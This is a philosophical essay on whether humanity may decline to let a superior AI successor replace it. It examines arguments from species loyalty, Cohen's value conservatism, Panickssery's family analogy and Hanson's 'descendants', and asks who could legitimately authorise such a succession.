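Suppose people had run every test they wanted and learned that a successor's future would be worth 100 and humanity's 20, but the successor needed everything humans have, so only one of the two futures could happen. If only the amount of value matters, people should let the successor replace humanity. To justify refusing, they would need a reason that outweighs the 80 units of value lost.

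Most people already accept reasons of this kind. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) describe a rescuer on a pier who has time to save either two drowning strangers on one side or one drowning person on the other. Normally she should save the two. But if that one person is her brother, most people think she may save him. Her reason is agent-relative, meaning that she has it because of her own tie to him and another rescuer would not have it. She can save him without believing that he is worth more than two strangers.

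If people's tie to humanity is at all like her tie to her brother, they may be allowed to decline to help a better successor. That permission would defeat the fourth premise, even if helping were also permissible.

### Williams and the benevolent aliens

Bernard Williams thought people do have such a tie. He denied that there is any cosmic standpoint, so he claimed only that humans matter more to us than other creatures do, not that they matter more absolutely. In *The Human Prejudice*, he points out that when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking how clever or self-aware the victims are.

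The philosopher Peter Singer would replace this with a test of each individual's abilities. He thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because of abilities such as self-awareness and rationality, and a successor would presumably score higher on these than we do. Williams asks why such abilities should count when being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we value human beings too. Another is that the world is simply better for containing them, but that assumes the cosmic standpoint again.

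Williams then imagines visitors from space. If they came to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. But suppose they are kind and reasonable, and have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have. They have learned that too much pride in one's species or culture makes a society unstable, so they intend to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, a moral idea that people already have but seldom need to put into words, because no other creature on Earth can argue with them about it.

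In the last version of the story, the aliens conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. The collaborators might be reluctant to agree, but Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that this wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

The collaborators have a better answer than Williams allows. They can say that killing anyone who wants to live is wrong, whatever their species, and that the aliens ought to accept this too. A follower of Kant can say this, though a strict utilitarian can't. A better test of loyalty to humanity is a case where the aliens kill nobody and only ask people to have no more children, as Shiller proposes. Someone who still objects on behalf of humanity, and not just on behalf of would-be parents, is relying on the loyalty Williams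 describes.

We can still ask whether that loyalty is good. A soldier in an unjust army knows which side he is on and may still have a duty to desert. Williams himself admits that loyalty to a group often comes with lies about outsiders and violence.

He also points out that even if humans and aliens shared all their moral principles, those principles might not settle how they should live together. The best they could manage might be a pact not to attack each other, with each side living at a distance. In a large universe, the choice between 20 and 100 may seldom arise in its original stark form.

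### The charge of speciesism

The physicist Max Tegmark writes in his book *Life 3.0* that Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist, meaning that Musk treated a form of life as inferior just because it was made of silicon and not carbon. This is a fair complaint against a person who would torture a digital mind because it runs on chips. It doesn't apply to the rescuer on the pier, because she doesn't think the two strangers are inferior to her brother.

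A stronger version of the charge compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to a race. If the rescuer had saved the one person because that person was white and the other two were not, people would not accept this as an excuse. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call this the "discriminatory partiality" objection.

Williams replies that racists have seldom offered race by itself as a reason. They either discriminated without explanation or, when challenged, made false claims about black people's intelligence or character. "It's a human being", however, works as a reason without such support. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, reports Savulescu's answer that this difference is an accident of history. A racist could say "he's white" and offer nothing more, and a defender of humanity could make up bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau sides with Williams. He says Williams was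 describing how these attitudes actually work, and adds that a fact about us can be a deep one even if it might have been otherwise.

Savulescu is right on the main point, because a racist who gave up his false beliefs and simply preferred his own race would still be wrong, though more honest than before. Williams concedes that the difference he found doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice.

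Pugh and colleagues suggest judging partiality by the value of the relationship behind it. Being partial to a brother is reasonable because that relationship is valuable, whereas sharing a skin colour is not a valuable relationship. Shared humanity is somewhere in between. Most humans are strangers, but they depend on one another's work, inherit one another's discoveries and can usually make themselves understood. That gives people some reason to favour humans, though a much weaker one than the rescuer has to favour her brother.

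People who decline to create a successor don't discriminate against it, because it doesn't exist. A government that wanted fewer black children to be born couldn't use this defence, because its policy would insult and threaten black people who are already alive. Once a successor existed, people who denied it legal protection merely because it was made of silicon would be acting as racists do.

Loyalty to humanity also does not require a low opinion of other beings. Grau finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing", and he allows that an animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. He claims only that being human is one of the things that can matter morally, and leaves open when and how much it matters.

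Sutton has a different worry. He warned Patel against feeling entitled, as if things should always go humans' way because they were here first. Being first does count for something. A family living in a house may stay there without having to show that it deserves the house, even if a nicer family would make better use of it. But it can't claim every empty field in the county. If humans are in a similar position, they may keep the Earth and whatever they need to live well, but Sutton's warning is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being first entitles humans to the whole galaxy.

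### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a defence that doesn't depend on belonging to a group. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose a museum can get a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one it already has. Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen thinks a curator who happily made the exchange would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty.

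Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing apart from how much value it contains. People may value it as the particular valuable thing it is, which Pugh and colleagues illustrate with a plan to knock down the Great Pyramid and build a grander one on the same spot. People may also value a thing because of its relation to them, as a family might keep a battered dining table because a dead relative made it.

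He thought people have both kinds of reason to preserve humanity, because humans are valuable creatures and also because "they are us". Even if genetic changes could remove bad features such as envy, he wouldn't want to remove all of them. He guessed that this was partly because they belong to the package that people cherish.

Cohen's first reason has an advantage over Williams's loyalty, because someone who isn't human could share it. An alien with no ties to us would have a reason not to destroy humanity, just as we have a reason not to knock down an alien's pyramid. A successor deciding what to do with us would have the same reason. Once the successor existed, people would also have a reason not to delete it and install an improved version.

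Critics have doubted that such a bias is rational. *Question of Conservatism* (2008), a blog post about an early draft of Cohen's essay, agrees that nobody wants to swap their loved ones for people they would get on with even better. It concludes that love distorts our preferences in ways that may be fortunate but aren't strictly rational, and criticises Cohen for turning this distortion into a principle.

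Nebel's objections are more damaging, because they describe cases where Cohen's principle gives the wrong answer. A pleasant sensation is valuable, but nobody has a reason to hold on to it when a slightly better one is available. Cohen's example of something worth preserving was All Souls, his Oxford college. Nebel imagines that it has become a Christian rock label but could change back. If the label has some value, Cohen's principle gives people a reason to preserve it and no reason to restore the college.

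Other critics think Cohen's examples don't require a special bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new pyramid would have no pharaohs in its past, so it might not be better. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also argues that our judgments about Cohen's cases fit ordinary theories of value just as well as his, though it offers another case that would favour him. If history explains these judgments, Cohen gives people no further reason to refuse a better successor. We supposed that humanity's future was worth 20 and the successor's 100 after counting everything, including humanity's long past.

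Nebel proposes a narrower view, on which we should be conservative about valuable things that can themselves fare well or badly, such as people but not statues. This fits the common judgment that it would be monstrous to replace a friend with someone slightly happier, and it does not imply that we should keep a pleasant sensation rather than replace it with a better one. But it protects people as individuals. If the last generation of humans lived full lives and chose to have no children, it is hard to say who would have lost anything, unless humanity can fare well or badly apart from its members.

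Pugh and colleagues note that Cohen's bias is also limited, because he lets a large enough gain outweigh it, though people may still mourn what they lose. In the example, someone who counted humanity at twice its value would compare 40 with 100 and still have to favour the successor. She could favour humanity only if she counted it at more than five times its value. If the successor were worth 1,000, she would have to count humanity at more than fifty times its value. Few people would have so strong a bias, just as few curators would keep a statue if they could replace it with one fifty times as fine.

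### Panickssery's comparison with a family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery concedes more to successionists than Williams or Cohen does. In *Why I Am Not a Successionist*, she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that made biological humans necessary. She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she doesn't think she has to show that her relatives are better.

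She has no objection to gradual change if each generation comes from the one before and has its approval, so she would accept chimpanzees turning into humans over millions of years. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Humans slowly altering themselves into posthumans would resemble the first case, while building a separate machine to replace humanity would resemble the second.

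Her family example gets much of its force from the killing and sterilising, which would be wrong even if she did it to strangers. Suppose instead that all her cousins decided not to have children and left their money to some delightful neighbours. She might be sad that the family was ending, but nobody would have wronged her. The example is therefore a very good argument against forcing people out, but a much weaker one against a succession they chose.

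One of Panickssery's readers objected to her appeal to biology. He has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it, so the fact that a preference is inborn doesn't show that anyone should act on it. That is true, but Panickssery can reply that she has thought about her love for her family and approves of it, while he can't say the same of his urge. The reader also suggested that people might one day create beings who inspire more love than humans do. Before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when watching a child play and learn.

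Panickssery thinks strangers can all agree that everyone has a right to prefer their own, though she doesn't expect them to prefer her family to theirs. This rule treats everybody alike, which answers the complaint that partiality is just selfishness. But it raises the question of what counts as a person's own, and some people would include machines.

### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks partiality favours AI. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), he writes that evolved creatures have robust habits of being wary of coexisting rivals, even similar ones, and of indulging their descendants, even very different ones. He classes future AIs as descendants rather than rivals because they don't exist yet.

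He means "descendant" literally. Evolution by selection needs only things that cause similar things to exist later, and DNA is just one way to do this. He says that human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, as people copied each other's behaviour. Someone who picks up your habits is your descendant in this sense, and so is a novel written by you or by an author you influenced. If you kick one pebble into another and the second starts moving, even that pebble is technically your descendant, though a poor one, since it has little in common with you and soon stops.

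If pebbles are descendants, being a descendant can't be enough to deserve our help. Hanson therefore adds that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by this standard, because they are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can.

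A superior successor does well on inheritance and spreading but badly on the other two counts. It would need our support less than any child does, and if it displaced humanity, it would do enormous harm to our other descendants. By Hanson's test, people have more reason to indulge an AI that lives alongside their grandchildren than one that replaces them. His claim that AIs are not rivals is also true only until someone builds them. After that, they exist alongside us, and the first habit he describes would make us wary of them.

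Several readers told him that he had shown at most that the word applies, not why anyone should care. One wrote that people care about particular children they know, and about humanity because of what humans have in common. Another thought AIs would be so unlike us that they "might as well be alien invaders".

We can test Hanson's two ingredients, causation and resemblance, separately. A man whose cigarette starts a forest fire has no duty to help it spread. A stranger on a distant planet might happen to resemble you more than your daughter does, in face, opinions and sense of humour, yet you wouldn't leave him her inheritance. Combining the two gives you a little more reason to care. If a company secretly made a copy of you, you might well feel some concern for it, but you could still put your daughter first, because you raised her and the two of you have a life together.

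Some people might come to love a machine that shared their lives, and they could then reasonably be partial to it. But this partiality would arise after the machine was made, so it can't be the reason to make it. Nebel describes an argument by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that valuing something involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and that people can be acquainted only with what exists. If Scheffler is right, nobody is attached to a successor that hasn't been made yet.

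The same argument counts against partiality to the humans of the far future, since they don't exist either. One critic of such partiality said that he felt no more attachment to a human civilisation ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs, and that neither was "us". The best reply is that people can be attached to something that exists now and continues. A woman may love a choir older than she is and want it to go on after her death, with singers she will never meet. She may love a language, a religion or humanity in the same way. Her love for the choir doesn't depend on DNA, so Hanson is right to that extent. She might even welcome a machine that joined and learned the songs, though she would feel differently about one that dissolved the choir and recorded better music by itself.

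### Who may decide

Even if all these defences fail and people have no right to prefer humanity, it doesn't follow that anyone able to bring about succession may do so. If a man comes home and finds that his neighbour has demolished his house and built him a better one, he can agree that it is better and still be angry, because it wasn't the neighbour's decision. A city may sometimes take a house to build a hospital, but it has to follow a law, hear the owner's objections and pay him.

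No institution has the authority to decide humanity's future. If Sutton is right that nobody can act for humanity as a whole, then nobody can give a laboratory humanity's permission to begin succession.

It is hard to say what would count as permission. Requiring everyone to agree would let a single objector block the change, while a majority could vote away things that no majority should control. One reader of Panickssery's post suggested that most humans might decide, after careful thought, that having a child without enhancements is child abuse, and forbid it. A fair vote would then have taken something important from parents who disagreed. Individual consent works better for changes that people can make to themselves. A volunteer needs nobody else's permission to give up her ordinary mind for a brain implant, but she can't consent on her neighbours' behalf to a being that would govern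 them all.

A defender of succession can reply that refusing also imposes a decision on people without asking them, including a dying man who might gladly trade human rule for a cure. But he could get the cure from an AI that doesn't replace anyone, and refusing now, unlike succession, leaves the decision open.

One opponent of successionism recommends a kind of territoriality, arguing that people may own and defend their part of the universe. They may also pursue goals simply because the goals are theirs, he argues, even if somebody has "proved" that another use of their atoms would be better. Another writer answered that the founders of an AI company could make the same argument about their company, and a powerful AI could make it about everything in reach. So if everyone just pursues what they want, succession may happen anyway.

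The territorial view can answer this objection if it includes respect for other people's territory. A company's right to its own buildings doesn't extend to a project that would take away everyone else's future, just as a man's right to light a fire in his garden doesn't include letting it spread to his neighbour's. The critic's stronger point is that people might lose control without anyone violating their property rights, as in Ball's example of companies that delegate to AI. To prevent that, people would also need laws that forbid anyone to hand over certain rights, such as the right to vote.

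Another of Panickssery's readers proposed dividing space, much as Forethought does. People with ordinary attachments to friends, family and biological life would get everything within a billion light years, and people who want to maximise value impartially would get the rest. Someone replied that this wasn't a fair trade, because those with ordinary attachments don't want to risk all they care about on a small chance of somebody else's utopia. Both sides would still have to agree to the division, however generous the offer.

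Surveys could partly answer whether most people would accept replacement. Panickssery thinks it highly likely that most people don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Another participant in the discussion guessed that preferences about what should come after humans vary so much that no outcome would appeal to more than half the population. Both could be right, since people who reject replacement may disagree about what they want instead.

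The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey*, which accompanied Tegmark's book, published the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it. One of its headings is "Do you want superintelligence?" Someone could say yes without accepting succession, because they may want a superintelligence that cures cancer and obeys people. The respondents also chose to take a survey about superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be typical of the public. To measure consent to succession, pollsters would have to ask a representative sample whether they accept the end of human control, or of humanity, and what they would want in return.

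Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that this gives an advantage to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That wouldn't show that successionism is false, and comfort may also lead people to believe that humanity deserves to continue. But if Kulveit is right, some people who say they accept succession may be trying to make peace with something they think they can't stop. Pollsters could check this by asking the same people whether they would still choose succession if they were sure that humanity could safely refuse it.
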